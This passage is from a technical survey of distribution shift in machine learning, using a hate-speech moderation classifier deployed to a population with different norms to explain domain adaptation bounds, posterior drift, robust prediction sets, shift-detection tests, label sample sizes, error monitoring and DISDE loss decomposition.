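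The proof bounds the distance between the source and target label frequencies by the sum of three distances: from the source labels to the classifier's outputs on source posts, from those outputs to its outputs on target posts, and from the target outputs to the target labels. The second is at most d_JS(Z), the distance between the source and target features, because the classifier's outputs depend only on the features. The first and third are at most the square roots of the source and target errors, respectively. The more closely the features match, the more of the gap between the label frequencies must come from errors.

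If the features are perfectly aligned, the classifier must flag the same share of posts in both populations. Under the earlier label shift, hateful posts rise from 35% to 60% of the total, so no single flag rate can match both shares, and the two error rates must add up to at least 25%. This is a stronger bound than the 2.3% given by the formula with d_JS. Without any alignment, the source classifier errs on 11% of source posts and 10% of target posts, a total of 21%, so perfect alignment would be worse than no alignment.

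Equal label frequencies don't guarantee low error either. In the example on (−1, 0) and (1, 2), each label makes up half of both populations, so the lower bound is zero even though the errors sum to 1. The bound is also zero for preference data with shuffled replies, however much the two populations' preferences differ.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect in three collections of digit images, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, whose digits occur with different frequencies. They trained DANN on four combinations of source and target. Accuracy on the target images rose quickly in the first ten or so iterations, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source images kept improving. The theory predicts this pattern if alignment eventually becomes too strict, but the collections also differ in appearance, and mismatched digits could produce the same decline. The researchers saw a similar pattern when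 they unbalanced the labels on purpose, which supports the theory more directly. A developer without target labels would not know when to stop training, because source accuracy keeps rising after target accuracy peaks.

### Generalised label shift

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, propose a different alignment target, in which the distribution of features given the label, P(Z|Y), is the same in both populations while P(Y) may differ. Ordinary label shift requires this of the raw inputs, which is unrealistic for, say, two sets of digits in different styles. Generalised label shift requires it only of the features, such as the outline of a handwritten 3, which might look alike in both sets even if the images do not.

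The method first estimates the target label frequencies, much as black box shift estimation does. It then weights the source examples by label and aligns the weighted source features with the target features. If 60% of target posts are hateful, 60% of the weighted source data will be too, and alignment no longer forces the classifier to flag too few posts. The researchers modified DANN and two similar methods in this way. The new versions outperformed the originals, by a wide margin where label frequencies differed greatly between source and target.

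If generalised label shift holds, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the balanced error rate, which is the classifier's highest source error rate on any single label. On the platform, the classifier misses 8.6% of hateful posts and flags 12.3% of the others, so the limit is 24.6%. The two errors total 21% after the label shift to 60%, which is within the limit, but 32% (11% plus 21%) after the change in how jokes are judged.

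The guarantee fails there because the two populations apply the same label to different posts. Coarser features do not help, because merging any two of the three kinds of post still leaves P(Z|Y) different in the two populations. Merging all three satisfies the condition but discards all the information needed to classify posts.

Nothing in training would reveal the problem, because the estimated label weights are all 1 and the source features match the target features perfectly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that such a match implies generalised label shift under certain conditions. One condition is that each label occupies its own region of the feature space, with the same regions in both populations. Posts with the same features must then get the same label from source and target users, which amounts to assuming a shared norm. Another of their results allows for some errors, but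 its error bound includes the target error, which is what the developer wants to know.

They also mention that the two populations could have separate feature extractors, which would make different norms compatible with the condition. The target extractor could assign a sarcastic joke the features of an ordinary remark, while the source extractor assigned it those of an insult. But the developer would need to know that target users consider the joke harmless, which the unlabelled posts do not show.

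## What can be guaranteed with some target labels or a limit on the change

Unlabelled posts don't show how a new population judges them, so any guarantee against a change of norm needs extra information. A developer can collect labels from the target population, or assume a limit on how far its judgements differ from the source population's. Cai and Wei (2019) combine the two in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* and calculate how much the source labels then help.

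### The posterior drift model

In Cai and Wei's posterior drift model, the two populations have nearly the same inputs but label them differently. One of their examples is crowdsourcing, where a developer has many labels from the public and a few from experts. The public makes more mistakes than the experts, but should still be right more than half the time.

As before, let f_S(x) and f_T(x) be the probabilities that a source judge and a target judge call post x hateful. The model requires, for every x, that

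(f_S(x) − ½)(f_T(x) − ½) ≥ 0

The product is negative only if most people in one population call the post hateful and most people in the other do not. The two majorities must therefore agree on every post, although one may be much larger than the other.

The model also limits how weak the source majority can be:

|f_S(x) − ½| ≥ C |f_T(x) − ½|^γ

C is a positive constant, and γ is the relative signal exponent. Suppose C is 1 and 60% of target judges call a post hateful, which is 0.1 above half. If γ = 1, at least 60% of source judges must also call it hateful. If γ = 2, 51% is enough, because 0.1² = 0.01. Establishing a 51% majority takes about 100 times as many labels as establishing a 60% one, so source labels help less when γ is large.

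### Converting source labels into target labels

Cai and Wei measure success by the excess error, which is how far a classifier's target error exceeds the lowest possible one. With n_S source labels and n_T target labels, the smallest excess error that any method can guarantee is, up to constants,

(n_S^a + n_T)^(−b), where a = (2β + d)/(2γβ + d) and b = β(1 + α)/(2β + d)

- d is the number of features that describe an input.
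- β, between 0 and 1, is the smoothness of the target norm. At β = 1, the difference in judgement between two inputs is at most proportional to the distance between them.
- α is larger when fewer inputs split the target population almost evenly.

Without source labels, the same formula holds with n_T alone, so n_S source labels have the same effect in it as n_S^a target labels. With smoothness 1, two features and γ = 2, the exponent a is (2 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 2/3, and a million source labels are equivalent to about ten thousand target labels.

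| γ | Exponent a | Target labels that a million source labels count for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4/3 | 100 million |
| 1 | 1 | 1 million |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 250 |

When γ is below 1, a source label can be more useful than a target label. This happens if the source population is more decisive than the target population on the posts that divide the target population.

The unknown constants could be large, so these figures show how the value of source labels grows, but a developer can't use them to calculate how many source labels would replace one target label. The formula also assumes very little about the norm beyond smoothness, so learning is slow when there are many features. With two features and α = 1, quadrupling the labels halves the excess error. With 100 features, halving it would take about 2^51 times as many labels.

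Cai and Wei's method finds the source and target posts most similar to a new one and takes a weighted average of their labels. The best weights depend on γ and β, which a developer rarely knows, so a second version widens the search until one label clearly predominates. Its guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor in the sample sizes. They tested it on satellite images of farms and forests, with 50 expert labels and up to 800 from OpenStreetMap volunteers. It consistently beat a method that treated all the labels alike.

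*A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model* (Liu, Li and Shang, 2020) proves that learning can be faster if the source norm is also smooth, with a smoothness greater than γβ. In the example with γ = 2 and β = 1, that smoothness would have to exceed 2, but the paper's measure of smoothness only goes up to 1.

The excess error shrinks even if the developer has no target labels. This is consistent with the impossibility argument about populations A and B, who send identical posts but give some of them opposite labels, because the same-majority condition rules out one of the two populations.

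### When the majorities disagree

The condition is natural for satellite images, because a piece of land is either a farm or a forest, and a volunteer who disagrees with the experts has probably made a mistake. It is less natural for norms, where neither population's labels are a noisy copy of the other's.

On the platform with three kinds of post, the probability that a judge calls a joke hateful falls from 0.7 to 0.2. The product is (0.7 − 0.5)(0.2 − 0.5) = −0.06, so the condition fails and the guarantee does not apply. More source labels would only make the classifier more likely to flag jokes.

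The condition depends on whether the majority flips, not on how far the norm moves. It allows a drop from 0.95 to 0.55 but not one from 0.52 to 0.48, even though keeping the old rule after the second drop adds only four percentage points of error on the affected posts, compared with 60 for the jokes.

Small panels are a poor test of the condition because a panel of five can easily disagree with its country's majority. If 55% of people in one country and 90% in another call a post hateful, the two majorities agree, but the majority votes of five-person panels from the two countries differ 41% of the time.

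However, if the national majorities agree on every post, two panels should agree at least half the time on average. The American and Chinese panels agreed on 42% of Multi3Hate's few LGBTQ+ memes, which suggests that the two majorities disagree on some of them, although chance could explain why agreement fell below half.

### Training on a mixture of labels

If the developer has some target labels, one option is to train on both sets together. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, analyse what happens where the majorities disagree. Let u be the share of the total weight that the source labels receive. If jokes are equally common in both populations, the probability that a joke is hateful in the weighted data is

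0.7u + 0.2(1 − u)

This exceeds one half when u is above 0.6. Below that weight, the best classifier for the mixture leaves jokes alone, as the target users want. In general, the critical weight is 1/(1 + r), where r is the strength of the source majority times how often the input occurs in the source, divided by the same product for the target. If jokes make up half of the target's posts and a fifth of the source's, the critical weight rises to 0.79.

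A developer who pools 10,000 source labels with 1,000 target labels gives the source 91% of the weight, so the classifier will flag jokes. Lowering the source's weight fixes this, but also makes less use of the source labels for insults and ordinary remarks, where the populations agree. A weight just below the threshold, such as u = 0.59, isn't safe either, because the probability for jokes in the mixture is then 0.495 and the classifier would need a great many labels to learn that this is below one half.

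Chen and Feng also prove a limit on what source labels can contribute. They consider populations whose inputs have the same distribution and whose norms each change across a flat boundary, with the source boundary tilted away from the target's. Up to constants, m source labels then count for

s² / (1/m + τ²)

target labels. Here s is the strength of the source judgements in the target's direction and τ is the tilt. With s = 1 and τ = 0.1, the two majorities disagree on only about 3% of inputs. A thousand source labels then count for about 91 target labels, and a million for about 100. No number of source labels can count for more than that, because even exact knowledge of the source norm leaves several possible target boundaries. Under Cai and Wei's condition, by contrast, the value of source labels grows without limit.

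Because a developer usually doesn't know the tilt, Chen and Feng propose training a classifier on both source and target labels and comparing it with a rough boundary estimated from separate target labels. If the two disagree on inputs where the target labels already make the answer clear, the developer discards the combined classifier and uses one trained only on target labels. When the target norm fits the model, the expected excess error is at most a logarithmic factor worse than with target labels alone, even if the source labels are arbitrary.

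The researchers have not shown how to compute this check efficiently, so their simulations used cross-validation on the target labels. With 50 target and 1,000 source labels, pooling them was worse than ignoring the source labels once the researchers had rotated the source boundary by 90 degrees. At 135 degrees, cross-validation discarded the source labels in all 100 runs.

Discarding source labels can be wasteful. If source users reliably label as hateful what target users consider harmless, a developer who knows this can reverse the source labels and learn a good deal from them. Ordinary weighting can ignore a label but cannot reverse it. Chen and Feng construct a case in which the best weighting method and the best unrestricted method both eventually succeed. But when the target sample is at most half the size of the source sample, the ratio of the weighting method's worst-case error to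 the unrestricted method's grows exponentially with the size of the source sample.

### Learning how the boundary moved

In *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift*, Wang and Ning (2025) allow the source and target majorities to label inputs differently, but assume that a few numbers describe the difference. Their method takes the region of inputs that the source majority would label positive and shifts or rotates it to fit the target labels.

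In moderation, a similar assumption would be that both populations rank posts in the same order of severity but draw the line at different places. The developer would need to learn only one number, the new threshold, which takes far fewer labels than learning a norm from scratch. The assumption suits a population that is stricter or more lenient about everything, but not one whose strictness varies by topic. Wang and Ning review alternatives, including a model by other researchers that divides the inputs into regions and lets the two norms be related differently in each.

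Wang and Ning guard against a wrong assumption by splitting the target labels in half. They use one half to fit the transformation and to train a second classifier on target labels alone. They use the other half to choose among the transformed classifier, the target-only classifier and the original source classifier.

### Preparing for the worst change within a limit

Without target labels, a developer can assume that the norm has moved no more than a chosen distance and prepare for the worst case within that distance. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, treat the visible and hidden shifts separately. They reweight source examples to match the target inputs, then form prediction intervals that allow for every conditional distribution within a certain f-divergence of the source's. An f-divergence, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution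 is from another based on the ratio of their probabilities.

*Robust Validation* (2020) shows that a developer can protect prediction sets in this way by raising the coverage required on source data. The new level depends only on the type of divergence, the distance and the coverage wanted in the target population.

When only the judgement of jokes changes on the platform, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the target distribution from the source is 0.2 × 0.53 = 0.107. Within that distance, an event with a source probability of 1.5% can reach a probability of 10%, so the sets must cover 98.5% of source judgements to guarantee 90% coverage in the target population. Giving insults a single label would miss 2% of source judgements. If all posts of a kind get the same set, every set therefore has to contain both labels, which makes the guarantee valid but means the sets give no information about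 any post.

A developer who knew that only the norm for jokes was in doubt could put both labels in the sets for jokes and one label in the others. These sets would cover 95% of judgements both before and after the change. The worst-case method requires more because it must also allow for populations that have changed their minds about insults or ordinary remarks.

*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) considers a narrower set of changes. The developer describes the possible shifts with a few parameters, limits the size of the shifts, and uses source data to estimate the worst loss within those limits. For norms, a parameter could be overall strictness or strictness about one topic. The developer doesn't have to guard against implausible changes, but the method only helps if the real change is among those the developer thought of.

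Worst-case reasoning is also a poor guide to which posts to flag. Suppose a judge called a joke hateful with probability 0.7 in the source data, and that probability could have moved by up to 0.2 in either direction. Flagging jokes then has a worst-case error of 0.5, and leaving them has a worst-case error of 0.9. If the limit is 0.5, the worst cases are 0.8 and 1. When the limit is symmetric, reversing the source rule never improves the worst case, but once the limit is wide enough, flagging at random has a better worst case (0.5) than flagging all jokes or leaving them all.

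All of these methods need the developer to supply the distance. The developer can't estimate it from unlabelled posts, which look the same however far the norm has moved. *Robust Validation* describes the choice as a longstanding problem. If the distance is too small, the guarantee may be false, and if it is too large, the sets become useless. Evidence from other populations might help, if norms tend to move by a predictable amount.

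### Predicting the hidden shift from the visible one

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) looked for such a pattern in 680 studies at 65 sites. The data come from replication projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments, including some on moral judgement.

Participants at every site saw the same material, so X in this work describes the participants, not the material. Covariate shift means that one site recruited, say, older people than another. Conditional shift means that people with the same recorded background answered differently at the two sites. The equivalent for moderation would be to fix one post and let X describe its judges by age, education and so on, much as the variable c did in the formula for a mixed population.

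The researchers used results from one site to predict those at another. Even after they adjusted for participants' backgrounds, their prediction intervals contained the true result too rarely. Some of the difference between sites therefore came from people with similar backgrounds answering differently at each site.

But this hidden difference was often no larger than the visible one after the researchers standardised both. They divided each difference in averages by the spread of the quantity among individuals, which makes age in years comparable with answers on a seven-point scale. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler used the visible shift to set the width of their intervals, which had valid coverage and were shorter than worst-case intervals based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

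This pattern has been observed empirically but not proved for all populations. Because it holds only "often", the hidden shift may have been larger at some sites, and a developer without target labels cannot identify them.

### The random-shift model

A simple model would produce such a pattern. It divides all combinations of background and answer into many small cells, such as "women in their thirties with a degree who call this joke hateful". Each cell is slightly more or less common in the target population than in the source, at random and independently of the others. Because the cells include the answers, both P(X) and P(Y|X) change.

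Under this model, one number δ governs the size of every difference. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, show that for any quantity measured in both populations, the difference between the two sample averages is approximately normal with mean zero and variance

(1/n_S + 1/n_T + δ²) × the variance of that quantity among individuals

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of people sampled. The first two terms are ordinary sampling error and δ² is the random shift. Since δ is the same for backgrounds and answers, a developer can estimate it from backgrounds and apply it to answers that nobody has collected.

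Suppose a platform has data on the backgrounds of 1,000 people from each population. The squared standardised difference between the populations, averaged across many characteristics, is 0.012. Sampling error accounts for 0.002, which leaves δ² = 0.01 and δ = 0.1. If 70% of source judges call a joke hateful, the standard deviation of individual answers is √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.46. The target population's figure should differ from 70% by about 0.1 × 0.46, or 4.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval is roughly 61% to 79%.

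That interval is far more informative than a worst-case one, but it depends entirely on the model. A true figure of 20% would lie about eleven standard deviations away. If the two populations have identical backgrounds, the estimate of δ is zero and the interval allows for almost no change in the norm.

A developer can check part of the model with the diagnostic plot described in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026), which shows differences between source and target. If the shift is random, the standardised differences should look like draws from one normal distribution, with more variance than sampling alone would produce (six times as much in the example with 1,000 people). A few very large differences would suggest a systematic shift. Without target labels, though, the plot can include only people's backgrounds, so it cannot show that their answers follow the same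 pattern.

*Predicting data value before collection* (2025) uses the same model to rank possible sources of training data before a developer pays for them.

### Does a launch in a new country qualify?

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler warn that the pattern may fail when the target site recruits people differently from the source. Under the random-shift model, populations differ because of many small influences with no common direction. This assumption is plausible for laboratories that accepted an invitation to run the same moral-judgement experiments in much the same way, but much less so for a company that deliberately takes its product to a new country.

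A country's law, religion and history can push many judgements in the same direction. In Multi3Hate, for example, when the Indian panel differed from the American one, it was mostly stricter. A random shift would instead make some groups stricter and others more lenient, so much of the change would cancel out in the average.

Recruitment usually changes as well. Paid annotators supplied the source labels, whereas the new users chose the product themselves. Differences in recruitment can also distort comparisons between groups of annotators. CREHate's Singaporean panel was much younger than its American one, so an estimate of δ from ages would be very large, but it would mostly reflect how the two crowdsourcing platforms recruit rather than how Singaporean and American norms differ. If a company recruited panels of the same age in both countries, the estimate would shrink without any change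 in the norms.

Jin and Rothenhäusler's model combines systematic and random change. The target population first differs from the source in certain recorded characteristics, and a random shift follows. They correct the systematic part with importance weights. For the random part, they pool source and target data, because weights would fit fluctuations that have no lasting cause. In three collections of multi-site data, the combined method had lower average squared error than reweighting alone, and it improved coverage where reweighted intervals had been too short.

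Their model could cover a launch that brings in younger users, if the source data include enough young people. It doesn't cover a country where people consistently judge a joke differently from people of the same age and education in the source data, because the systematic part can change only the mix of backgrounds. Adding nationality to the recorded characteristics doesn't help if the source data contain nobody from the new country to reweight.

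The conditions are more plausible when a company expands between similar regions of one country and recruits judges the same way in each. A company that has labels from many countries can also test the pattern by treating each country in turn as new, predicting the change in its norm from its users' backgrounds, and comparing the prediction with the labels. If the intervals contain the true answer often enough, they are a reasonable starting point for another country of the same kind, but not for one that differs from all the others in language, religion or law.

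## Detecting a shift and finding its cause

Once a model is running in a new country, its developer can compare the new users with the source population instead of assuming how much they differ. The users' posts and the classifier's decisions about them are free to collect. Labels from the users are expensive, so developers have good reason to learn what they can without them.

### Tests that need only inputs or predictions

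A two-sample test measures how much two samples differ and whether chance could explain the difference. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several of these tests as alarms for image classifiers:

- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the average similarity between two source inputs, plus the average similarity between two target inputs, minus twice the average similarity between a source input and a target input. To judge whether a value is larger than chance would produce, the developer shuffles the inputs between the two samples many times and recalculates it.
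- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of a single feature. With 32 features, the developer tests each at a significance level of 0.05/32, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%.
- A domain classifier learns to tell source inputs from target inputs on half of the data. If it beats guessing on the other half, the inputs differ.
- A chi-squared test compares how often the deployed model outputs each label, so it needs only predictions.

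On the platform with three kinds of post, let the similarity be 1 for two posts of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The MMD is then the sum of the squared differences between the shares. It equals 0.1² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.14 when users post more jokes, and 0 when they only judge jokes differently.

Rabanser and colleagues rotated images, added noise or removed part of one class, and measured how often each test detected the shift. The best method, Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the classifier's predicted probabilities, detected 47% of the shifts with 100 target images and 79% with 10,000. The chi-squared test on final labels detected 22% and 57%, and the domain classifier 21% and 67%. All of these shifts changed the images or the mix of classes, whereas a change of norms changes the right label for an unchanged image.

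The tests also detect harmless differences. For example, they detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

| Statistic | Source population | Only the inputs change | Only the judgement of jokes changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of jokes | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy of the best domain classifier | 50% | 65% | 50% |
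| Posts that the classifier flags | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Average predicted probability of "hateful" | 35% | 46% | 35% |
| Error (needs labels) | 11% | 18% | 21% |
| Jokes that users call hateful (needs labels) | 70% | 70% | 20% |

About 48 unlabelled posts are enough to detect the rise in the flag rate from 40% to 60% four times out of five. After the change in how users judge jokes, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate still raises an alarm only 5% of the time, however many unlabelled posts it uses.

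*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents a method that tracks a model's estimated errors instead of its inputs. It could detect an influx of the kind of post the model already got wrong. But its alarm depends only on the inputs received so far, so it too would miss a difference in norms that didn't change the inputs.

To find out whether a shift does harm, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the few inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target population and checking the model's accuracy on them. If the platform's new users post more jokes, these inputs will all be jokes. The model's error on them is 30% if the users share the source norm and 80% if they don't. The check works only if target users supply the labels, since labels from source annotators would give an error of 30% in both cases.

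### Testing whether two populations share a norm

With labels from both populations, a developer can test directly whether P(Y|X) is the same. If there were only three kinds of post, the developer could compare the share of "hateful" labels for each kind between the two populations. Real posts are nearly all unique, which makes the comparison much harder.

Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove that when inputs are continuous, a test that limits false alarms to 5% under every possible shared norm has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real difference. No input occurs twice, so even when source and target labels look very different, a finite sample can't rule out one shared norm that flips back and forth over tiny distances, much like the alternating source and target points in Ben-David and colleagues' impossibility example.

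Nobody believes that norms behave like this, so the solution is to assume that they don't. Lee, Cha and Kim describe two general approaches, one of which treats the population as a variable and tests whether it helps predict the label once the input is known. Many tests of this kind exist, but they assume that each example's population is random, whereas a developer usually fixes the two sample sizes. Randomly discarding a small part of the data solves this problem.

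The other approach reweights target examples so that their inputs are distributed like the source inputs. If the norms agree, the weighted examples should then resemble the source examples in their labels too. On the platform, 14% of source posts are jokes that a judge calls hateful. If target users post more jokes but share the source norm, 35% of their posts are jokes judged hateful, and giving jokes a weight of 0.4 brings that share back to 14%. If target users also judge jokes differently, the share is 10% before weighting and 4% after. The gap between 14% and 4% can only come from a difference in norms. This approach depends on accurate weights, and both approaches require that any post from one population could also have come from the other.

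The test in Hu and Lei's *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) is designed for a developer with many labelled source examples and far fewer from the target. Its statistic is about one half when the source and target norms agree. According to *De-Biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (2024), the shortfall from one half corresponds to the average total variation distance between the two norms. For yes-or-no labels, that distance at input x is |f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, the same disagreement that appears in Zhao and colleagues' error bound. Errors in the estimated weights can distort the false-alarm rate, so the 2024 paper adjusts the statistic to reduce this problem.

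A developer studying norms can show the same post to judges in two countries, an advantage over medical research, where a hospital can't observe the same patient in both. The developer can then compare the judges' labels with a McNemar test, as the CREHate researchers did, without estimating weights or assuming that similar posts get similar labels.

### How many labels a test needs

Often a developer only wants to know whether accuracy has fallen. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the formula. To detect a change from a known rate p₀ to p₁, the number of labels must be at least

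((z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.96, and for 80% power z_β is 0.84. When the platform's users change only their judgement of jokes, accuracy falls from 89% to 79%. The formula gives

((1.96 × 0.313 + 0.84 × 0.407) / 0.10)² ≈ 92

With about 90 randomly chosen posts, each labelled by a random target user, a developer would detect the fall in accuracy four times out of five. A continuity correction that NIST describes raises the number to 102. A one-sided test, which looks only for a fall, needs 74 before the correction. These figures treat the source accuracy as known exactly. If the developer instead estimates it from a sample the same size as the target sample, each sample needs about 210 labels.

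The number of labels needed grows quickly as the change gets smaller, and detecting a fall from 89% to 88% takes about 7,900. A developer who suspects a particular kind of post can use far fewer. Suppose the developer suspects jokes, asks seven target users about one joke each, and raises an alarm if at most two call it hateful. The alarm is raised 3% of the time under the source norm and 85% of the time under the new norm. Seven labels on jokes are therefore at least as useful as 92 on random posts.

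The calculation also assumes independent labels. If one annotator judges all 92 posts, the result measures how well the classifier agrees with that annotator, who may be unusually strict or lenient for the country.

An accuracy test can miss a change in norms. If the probability that a judge calls a joke hateful rises from 0.7 to 0.95 and the probability for insults falls from 0.9 to 0.65, the error is still 11%, but a test of P(Y|X) would detect the change. The same classifier is still the best one, though, so a developer who cares only about its decisions has nothing to correct.

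### Tracking error over time

The formula applies to a single test with a sample size fixed in advance. A developer who repeats a 5% test every day will almost certainly get a false alarm in the end. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a method that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as five percentage points of extra error.
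2. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the source error from labelled source data.
3. After each new target label, update a lower confidence bound on the target error. This bound has to hold at all times simultaneously, so it is looser than an ordinary one.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. This holds even if the labels arrive late or in batches and the target population keeps changing.

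With 10,000 labelled source posts, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the platform's source error at no more than 12.4%, so the alarm threshold is 17.4%. A target error of 21% will trigger the alarm, but only after at least about 500 labels, because the lower bound on the target error has to rise above 17.4%, not just above 11%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter bounds that account for the variance of the errors, which would trigger the alarm sooner.

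When the population keeps changing, the method can be slow to detect a shift because it tracks the average error since monitoring began. If the error is 11% for a year and then jumps to 21%, the average takes another 21 months to reach 17.4%. Starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any test does shortens the delay, but gives up the guarantee against ever having a false alarm.

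Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones, and that it matters less whether the cause is covariate shift or label shift. That is sensible for deciding when to investigate, but the type of shift matters when deciding what to do next. If the only change is that the platform's users post more jokes, the error rises to 18% and eventually triggers the alarm, yet retraining would not help because the classifier is already the best one available.

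Monitoring requires fewer true labels if another model can predict them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference, which estimates a quantity from a model's predictions on many inputs and then uses a few true labels to correct the average mistake. The correction works even if the model has the wrong norm. Suppose the model follows the platform's source norm, and its predictions give an error rate of 11% after users have changed their minds about jokes. Comparing those predictions with users' labels on a few posts will show that this estimate is ten points too low. But the number of labels saved depends on how well the model predicts target labels, so it is likely to be smallest where the norms differ most.

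### Appeals, complaints and ratings

Platforms already regularly receive free judgements from users who appeal against a decision, report a post or rate a reply, but these users are self-selected. The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals about Meta's decisions in 2024, of which 33% came from the United States and Canada, 25% from Europe, 7% from Central and South Asia and 3% from sub-Saharan Africa. Central and South Asia has about a quarter of the world's people, and the United States and Canada have about a twentieth. The number of users in each region explains part of the imbalance, but people also differ in how readily they appeal and whether they have heard of the Board.

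Regional weights could correct for unequal numbers of appeals, but not for users' tendency to appeal mainly when they disagree with a decision. For example, the platform might flag 40,000 of 100,000 posts, and authors might appeal 10% of the flags that most users would consider wrong and 1% of the others.

| | Source norm | After the judgement of jokes changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that a random user would reject | 20% | 45% |
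| Appeals | 1,120 | 2,020 |
| Appeals that are justified | 71% | 89% |

(For simplicity, the table treats every flag as simply right or wrong.)

The share of appeals that are justified is much higher than the share of flags that are wrong, and it rises by 18 percentage points when the share of wrong flags rises by 25. The number of appeals is a better signal, but it would also nearly double if the platform made appealing easier. Appeals against flags also provide no information about hateful posts that the classifier missed.

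Real overturn rates need the same caution. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) covers the first months of a body that settles disputes between users and platforms out of court. By the end of August 2025, the Centre had made over 1,500 decisions, more than three quarters of them against the platform. That rate covers only disputes that users chose to bring and that fell within the Centre's remit, about 3,300 of nearly 10,000. The Centre reports that in the vast majority of later disputes over suspended accounts, platforms did not provide the content, so it could not review the decision independently. Its work also concerns whether platforms applied their own policies properly, and a decision can follow the policy and still conflict with local readers' norms, as with Meta's rule on "shaheed".

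If people who dislike an assistant's replies leave instead of rating them, the average rating may rise as the mismatch in norms gets worse. Asking a small random sample of users about randomly chosen items is more informative than collecting ratings from a large number of volunteers.

### Splitting the loss between inputs and judgements

When labels show that accuracy has fallen, the next step is to find out how much of the fall comes from different inputs and how much from different judgements. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces a method for this called DISDE. It needs only enough target labels to evaluate the model, far fewer than training a new one would take.

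Two norms can only be compared on inputs that both populations send. DISDE therefore constructs a shared distribution of inputs, which gives most weight to those that are common in both:

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

As before, p(x) and q(x) are the source and target probabilities of input x. The method then moves from the source error to the target error in three steps:

1. Change the inputs from source to shared, and keep the source norm.
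2. Keep the shared inputs, and change from the source norm to the target norm.
3. Change the inputs from shared to target, and keep the target norm.

The three changes in error add up to the total. When users on the platform post more jokes, the shared distribution is 15% insults, 32% jokes and 53% ordinary remarks. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| What changes | Total rise in error | Step 1: inputs | Step 2: judgements | Step 3: inputs |
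|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the inputs | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Only the judgement of jokes | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Both | 32.0 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 13.4 |

DISDE identifies the cause correctly when there is only one. The last row is harder to interpret. DISDE attributes 16.1 points to the inputs there, although the extra jokes alone would have raised the error by only 7. The rest arises because users now write more of the posts that the classifier misjudges by their standards. Step 3 counts this as an effect of inputs because it takes the new norm as given. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that measuring one part of the input shift under the source norm and the other under the target norm is somewhat arbitrary. A large third term therefore doesn't show that the new norm is harmless there.

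To estimate the terms, the developer trains a domain classifier on equal numbers of source and target inputs. Each source example gets a weight equal to the predicted probability that it came from the target, and each target example gets the probability that it came from the source. A source joke gets a weight of 5/7 and a target joke gets 2/7. These weights never exceed 1 before rescaling, whereas ordinary importance weights can be very large. But if the populations hardly overlap, nearly all the weights are close to zero and the estimate of step 2 depends on a few unusual inputs.

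Each term points to a different remedy. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, deliberately leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. DISDE attributed much of the loss to step 2. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

They also trained models on data with too many people aged 25 or under. When the training data included nobody over 25, step 3 accounted for most of the loss, and new data from people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When older people were included but underrepresented, step 1 accounted for more of the loss, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

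DISDE can also use learned features instead of raw inputs. Cai and colleagues used it to examine DANN, an adversarial method for learning invariant representations, on satellite images from different years and regions. Compared with ordinary training, DANN reduced the loss from differences between the features but increased the loss from a changed relationship between features and labels, and it did no better overall. Zhao and colleagues' constructed example has the same trade-off, which this result shows in real data.

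### How common conditional shift is in WhyShift

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used DISDE to find out which kind of shift reduces performance most in practice. Their benchmark, WhyShift, has five datasets from US census and traffic records. The models predict outcomes such as whether someone earns over $50,000 or whether a taxi ride will take at least half an hour. They trained 22 kinds of model in 200 configurations each and compared their accuracy on source and target data.

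| Source and target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift | R² between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
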